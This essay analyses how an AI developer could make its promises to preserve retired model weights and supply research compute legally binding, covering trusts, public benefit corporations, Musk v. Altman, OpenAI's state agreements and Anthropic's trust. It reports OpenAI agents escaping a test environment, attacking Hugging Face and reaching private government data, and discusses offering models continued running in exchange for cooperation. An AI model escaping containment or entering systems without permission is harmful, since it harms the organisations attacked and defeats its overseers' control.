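If Pellworth owned its chips, it could give the trustee 2,000 of them, which would cost $60m at an assumed $30,000 each. The trust would also need money for replacements, or its chips would soon be obsolete. If chips last five years, they would need replacing five times in thirty years, bringing the total cost, including the original chips, to about $360m at constant prices.

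A company that can't transfer a contract can sometimes hold the benefit of that contract on trust for others. In the English case *Don King v. Warren* (2000), the boxing promoter Frank Warren had contracts with boxers that he couldn't assign, but the Court of Appeal ruled that he could hold the benefit of those contracts on trust for his partnership with King. Pellworth might similarly hold the benefit of part of a cloud contract on trust for research. The provider would owe nothing to the researchers directly, and it could still enforce its rules about who may use the machines.

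Pellworth's bare promise of 2% of its future chip-hours fails to create a trust for the same reason as the investor's attempt to put his future profits in trust in *Brainard*: the trustee has nothing yet to hold. A signed contract would give the trustee the right to sue Pellworth, which can be held in trust. The trust would then give someone a duty to enforce the promise, but it wouldn't make Pellworth any more able to keep it.

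Money avoids most of these difficulties. Pellworth's promised hours cost $52.5m a year at $3 each. If the trustee's investments earned 4% a year more than any rise in the price of compute, the deposit needed to pay for thirty years would be

$52.5m × (1 − 1.04⁻³⁰) / 0.04 ≈ $908m.

That is about 3% of Pellworth's assets, and the company would have to pay it while it was still financially healthy. A permanent trust would need about $1.3bn. Either sum would make the hours independent of Pellworth's later finances. This is probably the only version of the compute promise for which a trust is clearly better than a contract.

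### Charitable trusts and purpose trusts

Section 405 of the Uniform Trust Code lists the charitable purposes, which include relieving poverty, advancing education, promoting health and other aims that benefit the community. An archive that lets researchers study old models would probably qualify as education. Charitable trusts can last forever.

In England, *McGovern v. Attorney General* (1982) treated research as charitable if the subject was useful, the results would be shared and the public would benefit. A trust that kept weights secret for thirty years would struggle to show a public benefit. Pellworth's plan to admit researchers after five years would make that much easier, provided that they can publish their findings and the archive doesn't mainly serve as free backup storage for Pellworth.

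Someone might want to keep a model's weights for a reason that isn't charitable, such as a belief that the model ought to continue to exist. Section 409 of the Code allows a purpose trust for this. A person named in the deed or appointed by the court can enforce it. But the standard text limits enforcement to 21 years, nine fewer than Pellworth promised. California's statute also sets a 21-year limit. Section 408 covers the care of animals, so it wouldn't apply to a model.

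Delaware's statute is more permissive, accepting a trust for any declared purpose that is possible to attain. Such a trust can hold files or money without a time limit. The deed can name someone to enforce the trust, and if it doesn't, the Court of Chancery can appoint someone. Pellworth could use this law by choosing it in the deed and appointing a Delaware trustee.

English law usually rejects trusts for non-charitable purposes because nobody can enforce them. In *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952), the settlors had put shares in the company that owned The Observer in trust for purposes that included good relations between nations and the independence of newspapers. The court held the trust void for that reason and because its purposes were vague. A trust "to keep AI beneficial" would probably fail for the same reasons unless it was charitable.

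*Re Denley's Trust Deed* (1969) provides a narrow way round this rule. The court upheld a trust to maintain a sports ground mainly for a company's employees, who benefited directly and could go to court to enforce it. Pellworth could try a similar trust for researchers at named universities, but it would need a time limit.

### Trusts for AI systems

Some AI safety researchers have proposed that developers make deals with AI systems whose aims may differ from the developers' own. A system that admitted to such aims, or worked honestly despite them, would later get something it wanted. Developers might break their promises, so an independent foundation would hold the money for the deals and honour them.

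A Delaware purpose trust could hold model weights or computing power without treating the AI system as a beneficiary. Suppose a developer, Pellworth, gives a trustee $10m and promises a model that its weights will be kept and run for 10,000 chip-hours a year if it helps to find flaws in its own training. A panel would decide whether the model had helped, and a named person could sue if the trustee then refused to run it. At $3 per chip-hour, running it would cost only $30,000 a year. The deed would have to specify which version of the model the promise covers, since Pellworth might retrain it the following month.

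The model would still depend entirely on other people. It couldn't choose a new enforcer if the first one lost interest, and it would have trouble finding out whether the trust existed. The developer controls nearly everything a model sees during training and testing, so it could show the model a forged deed as easily as a real one. A trust makes it harder for Pellworth to break the deal, but this can affect the model's behaviour only if it has good reason to believe the trust exists.

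It is doubtful whether a trust for the welfare of AI systems could be charitable. English courts accept trusts for the welfare of animals in general, partly because they reason that kindness to animals improves people. A lawyer could make the same argument about AI systems, but it is untested, and a court might first want evidence that the systems can suffer.

A more direct approach would be to change the law so that the AI system itself could own property or make contracts. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a 2026 model bill for American states, would rule this out and bar AI systems from holding any legal rights. The bill's main aim is to make developers pay for catastrophes, and the ban would stop them from shifting the blame to the AI system.

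A purpose trust would probably survive such a law, because the trustee owns the property and a human enforces the deed. A deed that gave a model "the right" to be run would invite a challenge, but it could instead require the trustee to run the model, which would not depend on the model having any rights.

The bill could also affect a trust meant only for human researchers. A developer would be liable, even without fault, for catastrophic harm caused by its frontier models, including any harm that killed at least 100 people or did more than $1bn of property damage within a year. If a trustee published Pellworth's weights and someone used them to cause such harm, Pellworth might have to pay, even though it no longer controlled the weights. Pellworth would have a strong reason to write a deed that forbids publication or requires the consent of safety experts.

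### Musk v. Altman

The central issue in the best-known lawsuit over an AI developer's public promises was whether donations had created a charitable trust. Elon Musk gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, about $38m between 2016 and 2020. He claimed that he gave the money on the conditions that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and be open source. In 2019 OpenAI formed a for-profit subsidiary and transferred to it all the nonprofit's employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed. Musk sued in August 2024.

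In March 2025, US District Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial because whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up", as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. But she indicated she would be inclined to block it if Musk could prove the trust, according to Fortune (2025), which found legal experts unsure whether he could.

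OpenAI then argued that Musk had made an outright gift to a charity for its general work. Such a gift doesn't usually create a trust, while a gift for a specific purpose can. In January 2026 the judge sent the question to trial. She accepted that a condition can create a trust even if it matches what the charity already does, just as a gift to a research hospital "to support medical research" can. The evidence on whether Musk had attached his conditions was disputed.

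Pellworth can easily make clear whether it is making a gift or creating a trust. If it gave a university a set of weights with no conditions, the university could use or delete them as it chose. If it gave them "to keep for thirty years and make available to researchers", it would probably create a trust, and a signed deed would avoid a trial over what its old emails showed it intended.

Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury found that he had brought his remaining claims in that phase too late. The jurors decided that any harm had occurred before the cut-off dates for the three counts, which were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021 (International Business Times, 2026, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*). Musk had argued that OpenAI changed so gradually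 that he discovered the truth only in 2023. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims.

Jurors were to skip the verdict form's remaining questions if they found that a claim had been brought too late, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains. The court therefore never decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had breached it or whether Microsoft had helped. Even if Musk had won, the remedy might have been hard to decide, because he would have needed to show how much say his gifts gave him over technology that others had also paid for. He wanted the court to reverse the conversion and remove OpenAI's leaders, but the judge was reluctant to undo what state attorneys general had negotiated, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*.

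Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, as Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026) reported. He couldn't normally do so at once, because his antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending and the case had no final judgment. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate judgment on the trust and related claims. By mid-August she had not done so and he had filed no notice of appeal, according to Mondaq. The judge had meanwhile appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that Musk had said he would appeal. (An appeal by his company xAI that reached the Ninth Circuit in the summer concerns trade secrets in a different case.)

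### Who may sue

A co-trustee, like the attorney general, can enforce a charitable trust. American law has been less consistent about whether settlors can. The Restatement (Second) of Trusts, a summary of trust law published in 1959, said they could not sue unless they had a special interest. The third Restatement and section 405 of the Uniform Trust Code say they can.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers followed the newer rule when she held that Musk could sue. She relied on a California case in which the court let a donor sue the foundation of the University of California, Los Angeles, over the terms of a gift that paid for a professorship. She found it didn't matter that Musk had given through intermediaries that legally owned the money before OpenAI received it. Her decision is persuasive authority, but it doesn't bind California's courts because she is a federal trial judge interpreting state law.

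The settlor's right to sue would help little in Pellworth's case because Pellworth is the settlor. After a takeover, the right would belong to a company whose new owners might be glad to see the trust fail. A researcher who had hoped to use the archive would often have too weak an interest to sue. The deed should therefore make a research council a co-trustee or give it an express power to advise the trustee. The third Restatement treats the holder of such a power as having a special interest. England allows any "person interested" in a charity to bring a case, but normally only with permission from the Charity Commission or a judge.

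Musk's defeat also shows why the enforcer needs regular information. The time limit for suing can start when someone should have discovered a breach, even if they didn't. Pellworth's trustee should send the council a yearly report listing each model, its latest storage check and any refused request for access. The council would then have to act promptly on any problems it reports. California's attorney general has longer to sue over a breach of a charitable trust, at ten years, but also has many other charities to supervise.

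### When the purpose no longer works

If the deed requires a type of disk that nobody makes thirty years later, a court can change that term without changing the trust's purpose. A more serious change, such as a law requiring the destruction of the weights, could make that purpose impossible to achieve.

Courts deal with this in charitable trusts through a doctrine called cy pres, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". Under section 413 of the Uniform Trust Code, a court can redirect the property if the original purpose becomes unlawful, impracticable, impossible or wasteful. The new use must be consistent with the settlor's charitable purposes. For example, if no machine could run Pellworth's old models, a judge might let the trustee spend the remaining money on preserving newer ones.

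Courts have been cautious about changing a trust's purpose just because the money could do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares worth about $10m to help people in Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the country. Within a decade the fund was worth more than $300m. Its trustee asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby, and in 1986 a California court refused because spending it in Marin was still possible.

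The Code's addition of "wasteful" may make such requests easier, and a compute trust could well need to make one. If the price of a chip-hour fell from $3 to $0.03, Pellworth's promised hours would cost $525,000 a year, and most of the $908m fund would not be needed. English courts can also act when a purpose is no longer a suitable and effective use of the property, taking account of the spirit of the gift and of social and economic changes.

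Cy pres doesn't apply to a non-charitable purpose trust. Under section 409 of the Code, money that the purpose doesn't need goes back to the settlor unless the deed says otherwise. If Pellworth changed owners, it could then profit by persuading a court that the trust had far more than it needed, so the deed should send any surplus to a named charity.

Pellworth can also reduce the need for a judge by listing acceptable substitutes in the deed, such as a newer model for one that no longer runs. The expert procedure for deletion, which the deed can copy word for word, is a better way to deal with a dangerous model, because a court might take months to approve a change of purpose. That is too long to keep a file that thieves are trying to steal.

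## Corporate control and agreements with attorneys general

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to protect their missions by settling who controls the company, but the company still owns the weights. This protects the public less directly than a trust would. If a charity held every voting share in Pellworth, it could choose directors who wanted to keep the old models. But Pellworth would still own the weights, and if the directors deleted them, the charity could do little more than replace the directors.

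The main advantage of control is that it covers future models. A trust can't hold a model that Pellworth hasn't trained yet, whereas the charity's directors would decide what to do with each new one. They could also respond to events that nobody foresaw when drafting a deed. But the same discretion would let them decide that the public would gain more if Pellworth sold its old weights and spent the money on something else.

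### What a PBC's charter requires

A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit, but Delaware's statute gives the directors wide freedom to balance it against other interests. A court will accept their decision if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and didn't choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve. Pellworth's directors could keep an old model for researchers or delete it to save the cost of guarding it, and either decision would probably survive a lawsuit. If the charter named "preserving released models for research" as the company's public benefit, deletion would be harder to defend, but the directors would still only have to weigh that benefit against other interests.

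Only stockholders can sue over this balancing duty. Under section 367 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, those suing must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed, either 2% or $2m worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough, in a company worth more than $1tn. Stockholders can sue whether they think the company has neglected the public or been too generous to it. The statute also rules out any duty to people whose only interest is in the public benefit itself, so a researcher whom Pellworth had shut out of its archive couldn't sue.

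Such a researcher might not even learn what the company was doing. A PBC has to report on its public benefit only every two years, and only to its stockholders, unless its charter or bylaws require more.

The charter is also fairly easy to change. Until 2020, a Delaware company needed two-thirds of the shareholder vote to stop being a public benefit corporation. Now the directors can propose the change and an ordinary majority of the shareholder vote can approve it, unless the charter sets a higher threshold.

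Musk's company xAI had given up the equivalent status in Nevada by May 2024. It had been a Nevada benefit corporation since its founding in March 2023, with a duty to consider society and the environment as well as its investors. Nobody outside xAI had a right to object to the change, and it attracted little notice until CNBC reported it in August 2025. Statutes of this kind commonly require a two-thirds vote for such a change, which is easy to get when a founder and a few allied investors own most of the company.

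The change may have made little difference. More than a year after it stopped being a benefit corporation, xAI kept Musk's promise to open its older Grok model. If xAI had broken that promise, benefit corporation status would not have helped anyone enforce it.

### A company with locked assets

English law offers a stricter type of company, the community interest company (CIC), which Parliament created in 2004 for businesses that serve a community. A CIC can trade and make a profit, but a legal "asset lock" lets it transfer assets only at full market value, to another asset-locked body such as a charity, or otherwise for the community's benefit. It can become a charity, but its owners can't convert it into an ordinary company the way xAI's owners converted theirs.

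The lock also limits what investors can earn. A CIC can normally pay private shareholders no more than 35% of the profits available for dividends. If it closes, it pays its debts, returns what shareholders paid for their shares, and gives anything left to another locked body. A public official, the CIC Regulator, can replace directors or sue in the company's name.

A leading AI developer could hardly raise money on these terms, because its investors are mostly paying for the chance that the company will be worth far more. A CIC would work better as an archive. Pellworth could keep its commercial business in an ordinary company and give a small English CIC a copy of each retired model, with a licence to let researchers use it.

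The lock would protect the value of the archive's assets but not necessarily the files. The CIC could lawfully sell its copies of the weights to a rival at full market price and spend the money on computer lessons for schools, if that served the community the CIC was set up to help. Pellworth should therefore write a ban on selling or deleting the weights into the CIC's articles, the English equivalent of a charter. Members with 75% of the votes could normally remove that ban, so Pellworth shouldn't hold that many votes itself.

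### OpenAI's agreements with two states

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In 2024 it planned to convert into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge the plan because a nonprofit's assets serve a charitable purpose, and Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025. According to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), the nonprofit took control of a new company, OpenAI Group PBC, that October and received a stake of about 26%, then worth $130bn. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation.

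The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms with California. The Foundation's control depends on its Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove directors, but so can other stockholders, as Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, pointed out in November 2025. The Foundation would still choose the replacement for any director they removed.

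OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to merge, sell material assets, change its mission or create other shares that can elect directors. The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a weakening of the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days don't start until the notice contains all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. He has no veto under the agreement, but the notice period gives him enough time to ask a judge to stop a deal.

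The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt the release of a model, even if the model meets the company's own standards. On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar conditions.

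The California agreement is binding because the attorney general can enforce it in the San Francisco Superior Court. It can end only if both parties agree in writing. This gives some protection against new management at OpenAI, but less against a new attorney general, who could agree to release the company from its terms. OpenAI and Microsoft also rewrote their AGI clause by mutual agreement, and the public has no more say over ending the California agreement than it had over that change.

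### Whether the agreements cover weights or compute

No term of the California agreement dedicates model weights or computing power to the public, but the approval and notice terms would protect some weights indirectly.

| What OpenAI Group might do | Foundation's approval | 21 days' notice to California |
|---|---|---|
| Merge with a company that would then control it | Required | Required |
| Sell the weights of its best models | Probably required, as a sale of material assets | Not required unless control changes |
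| Sell the weights of one retired model | Probably not required | Not required |
| Delete a retired model | Not required | Not required |

The safety committee might step in if a sale or deletion raised a safety question. Otherwise, OpenAI could delete every model it has retired without telling either state. Because the approval and notice terms differ, the Foundation could also approve a sale of the weights of OpenAI's best models, and California might learn of it only afterwards.

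Another term, closer to a holding commitment, requires OpenAI Group to provide, free of charge, the resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. These include access to AI models, research and staff. Computing power isn't listed, but the list isn't exhaustive, so the Foundation could argue that it needs computing power for a public research programme, for example. If the two disagree about those needs, the Foundation's board decides. The company can't end the contract that provides this support without the Foundation's written consent.

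On paper, the Foundation's right to the developer's resources is stronger than any a university is likely to negotiate. But the Foundation doesn't have to use this right, and the public can't exercise it on the Foundation's behalf. Any access to research and intellectual property must also preserve their commercial value, which would probably prevent the Foundation from publishing the weights of a current model.

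OpenAI had pledged that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purpose, according to CalMatters. By 2025 those assets were mainly a stake in a company. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers said the nonprofit would exchange its existing economic interests for shares and would "enjoy access" to the company's technology. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* interprets this access as a licence similar to the ones OpenAI gives its commercial partners. That seems right, although the nonprofit had already transferred most of its intellectual property to a subsidiary in 2019.

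In *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), defended the plan as a way to raise the capital OpenAI needed while giving the nonprofit both control and a share of the company's growth. The lawyers' letter added that the old structure had deterred many potential investors. OpenAI did need capital, since a nonprofit that couldn't pay for chips would have had little influence over AI. But the investors' reaction suggests that the nonprofit's control worried them less than it once had. SoftBank, which could have taken back $10bn of its investment if the restructuring failed, was content with the revised plan. Its finance chief said that "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's point of view, according to Obsolete.

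### The first year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) checked 20 of OpenAI's commitments under the agreements against public information. It rated five as compliant, presumed that eight more were being kept, and considered three potentially breached and one partly kept. It couldn't yet judge the other three. The coalition opposed the restructuring, so its ratings may be harsh. The eight presumptions are more telling, because they involve commitments that outsiders can't verify. For example, OpenAI hasn't published the contract that gives the safety committee a right of approval, so outsiders can't confirm that the right is still in force.

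There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and that its requests for information had caused other delays. He said the company hadn't pushed back.

The committee faced its hardest challenge in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents got out of a closed testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that it didn't need to be stopped. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company fixed the fault and resumed its cyber tests three days later. Not For Private Gain argues that these decisions cast doubt on whether OpenAI was putting its mission first. It acknowledges that nobody outside the company knows whether the committee had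 heard about the earlier warnings. A committee of part-time directors with no known staff of its own could easily have missed them.

The agreement also required OpenAI to appoint one more director who, like Kolter, would serve only on the Foundation's board. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. According to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), the Foundation then had 11 directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. If OpenAI Group wanted to sell its best models, those nine could approve the sale for the company and again for the Foundation. Christiano and Kolter couldn't win a Foundation vote without at least four of them.

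The same site notes that OpenAI signed a $20bn contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the agreement, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held Cerebras shares. This doesn't show that the contract was a bad one, but directors with shares in a supplier would find it awkward to give the Foundation some of the purchased computing power for free.

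OpenAI Group must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It had not published one by early September 2026, and the first was due around the end of October. Not For Private Gain asked that the report cover how often the safety committee had used its powers and what resources the committee had received. Figures like these would make the free-support term much easier to judge, but the agreement requires only that the report demonstrate progress, so OpenAI could comply without including any of them.

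A foundation can control a valuable company and still spend little on the public. At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held $140.2bn of shares in OpenAI and rights to another $26.8bn, but it gave away only about $41m that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation had held the new stake for only two months and couldn't easily have sold much of it. In March 2026 it announced that it would spend at least $1bn over the following year. American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets a year, which would be about $8.4bn for the OpenAI Foundation if the rule applied to it.

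Campaigners want California to review the agreement again before OpenAI sells shares to the public. A coalition that includes the Economic Security Project has asked the attorney general, Rob Bonta, to assess whether the Foundation's structure protects its assets well enough. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will remain in force after a listing. The agreement already requires the Foundation's approval and 21 days' notice before anyone weakens the Class N shares. But the Foundation's board may also choose to give up those shares. The notice term doesn't explicitly cover that choice, though giving up the shares would probably count as a change of control.

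### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in the San Francisco Superior Court. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and allowing its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also alleges that its unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people.

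In addition to the attack on Hugging Face, the complaint alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, and that agents reached private data on Australian government websites. It also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, as The Vanguard USA (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

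Neither claim is for breach of the 2025 agreement. The accounts by IBTimes UK, The Vanguard USA and the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) don't mention the agreement, so it is unconfirmed whether the 31-page complaint cites it in support. The facts would fit a claim under the agreement, since the directors had promised to consider only the mission in matters of safety, but Bonta would have to prove what they had considered. He can show that a public statement was misleading without knowing what the board discussed. The Unfair Competition Law also provides for penalties, while the agreement sets none.

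The state is seeking a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the return of money it gained unfairly, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum penalties for the two defendants would total $400,000. If it instead counted a misleading statement to each of a million customers, the maximum would be $5bn. Any penalty against the Foundation would come out of assets that are supposed to serve the public.

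Nothing in that list would secure weights or compute for anyone. The suit may make OpenAI's testing safer, but a developer that lost such a case on every point could still delete its old models.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has given control of its board to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company. Its trustees have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Anthropic described the trust's powers in the registration statement it filed in October 2026, before listing its shares on Nasdaq the next month.

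| Share class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| Class F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors | None |
| Class A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| Class N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
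| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Anthropic's Class N is unrelated to OpenAI's and has almost the opposite effect. If the board had seven seats, the trust would fill four and the co-founders could fill the other three. Even an investor who bought every Class A share would have at most 49.9% of the general vote and couldn't elect any director against the founders' wishes.

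The trust doesn't own the weights, but it has indirect power over them through the directors it elects. Those directors owe the same balancing duty as the rest of the board. The trustees can't order them to keep a model, but can replace them if they delete one. The trust also has no general vote on a merger, so it would have to rely on its directors to refuse one before it reached the stockholders.

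Anthropic announced the trust in 2023 as a purpose trust under Delaware law. It said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended this as a safeguard because the arrangement was experimental. Trustees can make serious mistakes, and nobody elects them. But the provision also lets stockholders, whom the trust is supposed to restrain, remove that restraint if enough of them agree.

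The Class F share changes who could use such an override. If the listed company keeps the rule and counts the founders' votes, outside investors can't reach a majority, let alone a supermajority, without them. The founders would then protect the trust against investors who wanted higher profits. But if the threshold were two-thirds, the founders could override the trustees with only another 16.6% of the votes, which one or two large shareholders might be able to supply. Delaware law normally lets a class of shares vote on a charter amendment that would weaken its rights, which would help the trustees. But a company can avoid needing such an amendment by building an override into the class's original rights.

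Critics doubted the trust well before the listing. Stein-Perlman argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that outsiders couldn't judge it, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or the size of the supermajority. The trust was in place in February 2026 when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development. The trustees may have agreed with that decision, so it doesn't prove they were weak, but it shows that a company can have independent trustees and still drop a public promise that many people thought was firm.

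Anthropic's trustees are more independent than the OpenAI Foundation's directors. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, while nine of the directors also sit on OpenAI's company board. But OpenAI's structure has a better enforcer, because a state attorney general supervises the Foundation as a charity and has a signed agreement with it. Anthropic was never a charity and has made no comparable agreement. According to Anthropic's 2023 account, the company itself and groups of long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust, but they may not want the trustees to put the public first.

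### A veto over particular assets

Pellworth could apply the idea of a special share directly to the weights. Its charter might create a single Archive Share, with no right to dividends, and give it to an independent research foundation. Pellworth would need the foundation's written consent to delete, sell or exclusively license the weights of any model it had released, however old or cheap the model was. It would also need consent to change this part of the charter, including through a merger.

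This would close most of the gaps in the California agreement. It would cover a single retired model as well as a sale of material assets, and the foundation could ask a Delaware court to block a sale before it happened. To avoid OpenAI's problem, no Pellworth director or employee could sit on the foundation's board, and Pellworth would pay for the foundation's staff and lawyers in advance. The charter could also forbid the foundation from selling or giving up the share, except to a similar charity with the attorney general's approval.

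Investors and lenders would object that the veto lowers the price Pellworth could get for its weights. A compromise would be to apply the veto only to models more than five years old, which are worth little to a buyer but are the ones Pellworth has promised to researchers. That would leave newer models unprotected for five years, so Pellworth would still need to deposit a copy of each model in escrow on release.

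The veto would do little to enforce the promise of computing power. The foundation could use it to stop Pellworth from deleting a file, but would need a contract to make Pellworth rent chips for other people to use.

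## What survives a sale or merger

A veto in Pellworth's charter helps only if it covers the type of deal proposed, and a company can be acquired in several ways. Suppose Pellworth has replaced its website statement with two contracts. A research archive has the escrow agreement and the standby licence to Pellworth's released models, and a research council has a right to 2% of the chip-hours Pellworth uses each quarter. A larger company now wants Pellworth's technology.

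| | Buyer purchases the shares | Buyer merges with Pellworth | Buyer purchases the assets | Buyer licenses the models and hires the staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two contracts | Bind Pellworth only | Bind the merged company | Bind Pellworth, and the buyer only if it agrees | Bind Pellworth only |
| Public benefit charter | Stays until the buyer changes it | Ends if Pellworth doesn't survive | Stays with Pellworth | Stays with Pellworth |
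| Archive's licence | Continues | Continues | Usually continues against the buyer | Continues |

An independent trustee keeps its copies in all four cases, since they no longer belong to Pellworth.

### Buying the shares

If a buyer purchases all of Pellworth's shares, Pellworth remains the same legal person, with the same contracts, debts and property. The archive and the council can enforce their agreements as before, but only against Pellworth. Courts rarely hold a shareholder liable for a company's obligations.

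The buyer can make both promises largely ineffective without breaking either. If another company in its group trains and releases the next models, Pellworth's promise to keep "every model we release" will not cover them. If the group also moves its computing work to that company, the council's 2% share will amount to very little computing power. The duty to perform a contract in good faith might help against a blatant attempt to avoid the promises, but a judge would be reluctant to stop an ordinary reorganisation.

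Pellworth's status as a public benefit corporation offers even less protection. The buyer can end that status with its own votes. Until then, the buyer would usually be the only stockholder able to sue over the directors' balancing duty. A foundation with the Archive Share would keep its veto over deleting or selling old weights, because the charter forbids the foundation to sell that share to the buyer.

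### Merging

In a simple merger, Pellworth ceases to exist as a separate company. Under Section 259 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, the buyer takes on all of Pellworth's property, debts and duties. The archive and the council could therefore enforce their contracts against the buyer itself, which puts them in a better position than a share purchase would.

The merger would make the compute promise harder to interpret. If Pellworth runs 100,000 chips and the merged company runs 500,000, the promised 2% could mean 2,000 chips or 10,000. The council would argue that the merged company has taken Pellworth's place in the contract, and the company would reply that nobody meant to promise a share of a much larger business.

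A merger can also remove charter terms that a direct amendment could not. In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), a Delaware judge held that preferred stockholders had no separate vote on a merger that replaced their shares, although they could have voted on a charter amendment that harmed them. Delaware's Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), because Avatex's charter gave such a vote on changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The Archive Share's terms need the same wording to protect it in a merger.

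Buyers of American companies often use a reverse triangular merger instead. The buyer creates a new subsidiary, which merges into Pellworth, and Pellworth's stockholders receive cash. Pellworth survives with the buyer as its owner, so the result resembles a share purchase. This matters if a contract forbids Pellworth to "assign" it without consent, because courts have disagreed about whether such a merger is an assignment. In *Meso Scale Diagnostics v. Roche* (2013), a Delaware judge held that it was not. In *SQL Solutions v. Oracle* (1991), a federal judge in California had reached the opposite conclusion about a software licence. Pellworth has links to both states, so its contracts should mention this kind of merger by name.

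The archive has to be careful about its own mergers too. American courts usually treat a non-exclusive patent or copyright licence as personal to whoever received it. In *PPG Industries v. Guardian* (1979), a federal appeals court held that a licensee's patent licences didn't pass to the company it merged into. If the archive became part of a university, it could lose its right to run the models unless the licence allowed the change.

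### Buying the assets

In an asset sale, the buyer chooses what to take, and the purchase agreement lists the property it is buying, the contracts it will take over and the liabilities it will leave with the seller. For example, a buyer might pay $6bn for Pellworth's weights and leave both research contracts with Pellworth.

A seller's liabilities normally stay with the seller, but American courts make exceptions under a doctrine called successor liability. A buyer is liable if it agreed to be, even by implication, if the deal was in effect a merger, if the buyer merely continues the seller's company, or if the parties arranged the sale to cheat creditors. A court looking for a disguised merger would ask whether Pellworth's stockholders had received shares in the buyer, whether the same managers were in charge, and whether Pellworth had closed soon afterwards. A large, established company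 that paid a fair price in cash would probably avoid liability under all of these exceptions. California adds an exception for defective products, from *Ray v. Alad* (1977), but it wouldn't help a research council.

The usual justification for the rule is that the seller receives a fair price that can pay its creditors, and that few people would buy a business if its unknown debts came with it. The rule works reasonably well for the compute promise, because the council could claim the cost of replacement hours from Pellworth, provided it acted before Pellworth handed the money to its stockholders. It works badly for the weights, because cash in Pellworth's account cannot replace a file that a buyer has deleted.

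The archive might also sue the buyer for interfering with its contract, since the buyer's lawyers would normally have read it before the sale. The archive would have to show that the buyer knowingly caused the breach and had no good justification. Just knowing about Pellworth's promise might not be enough.

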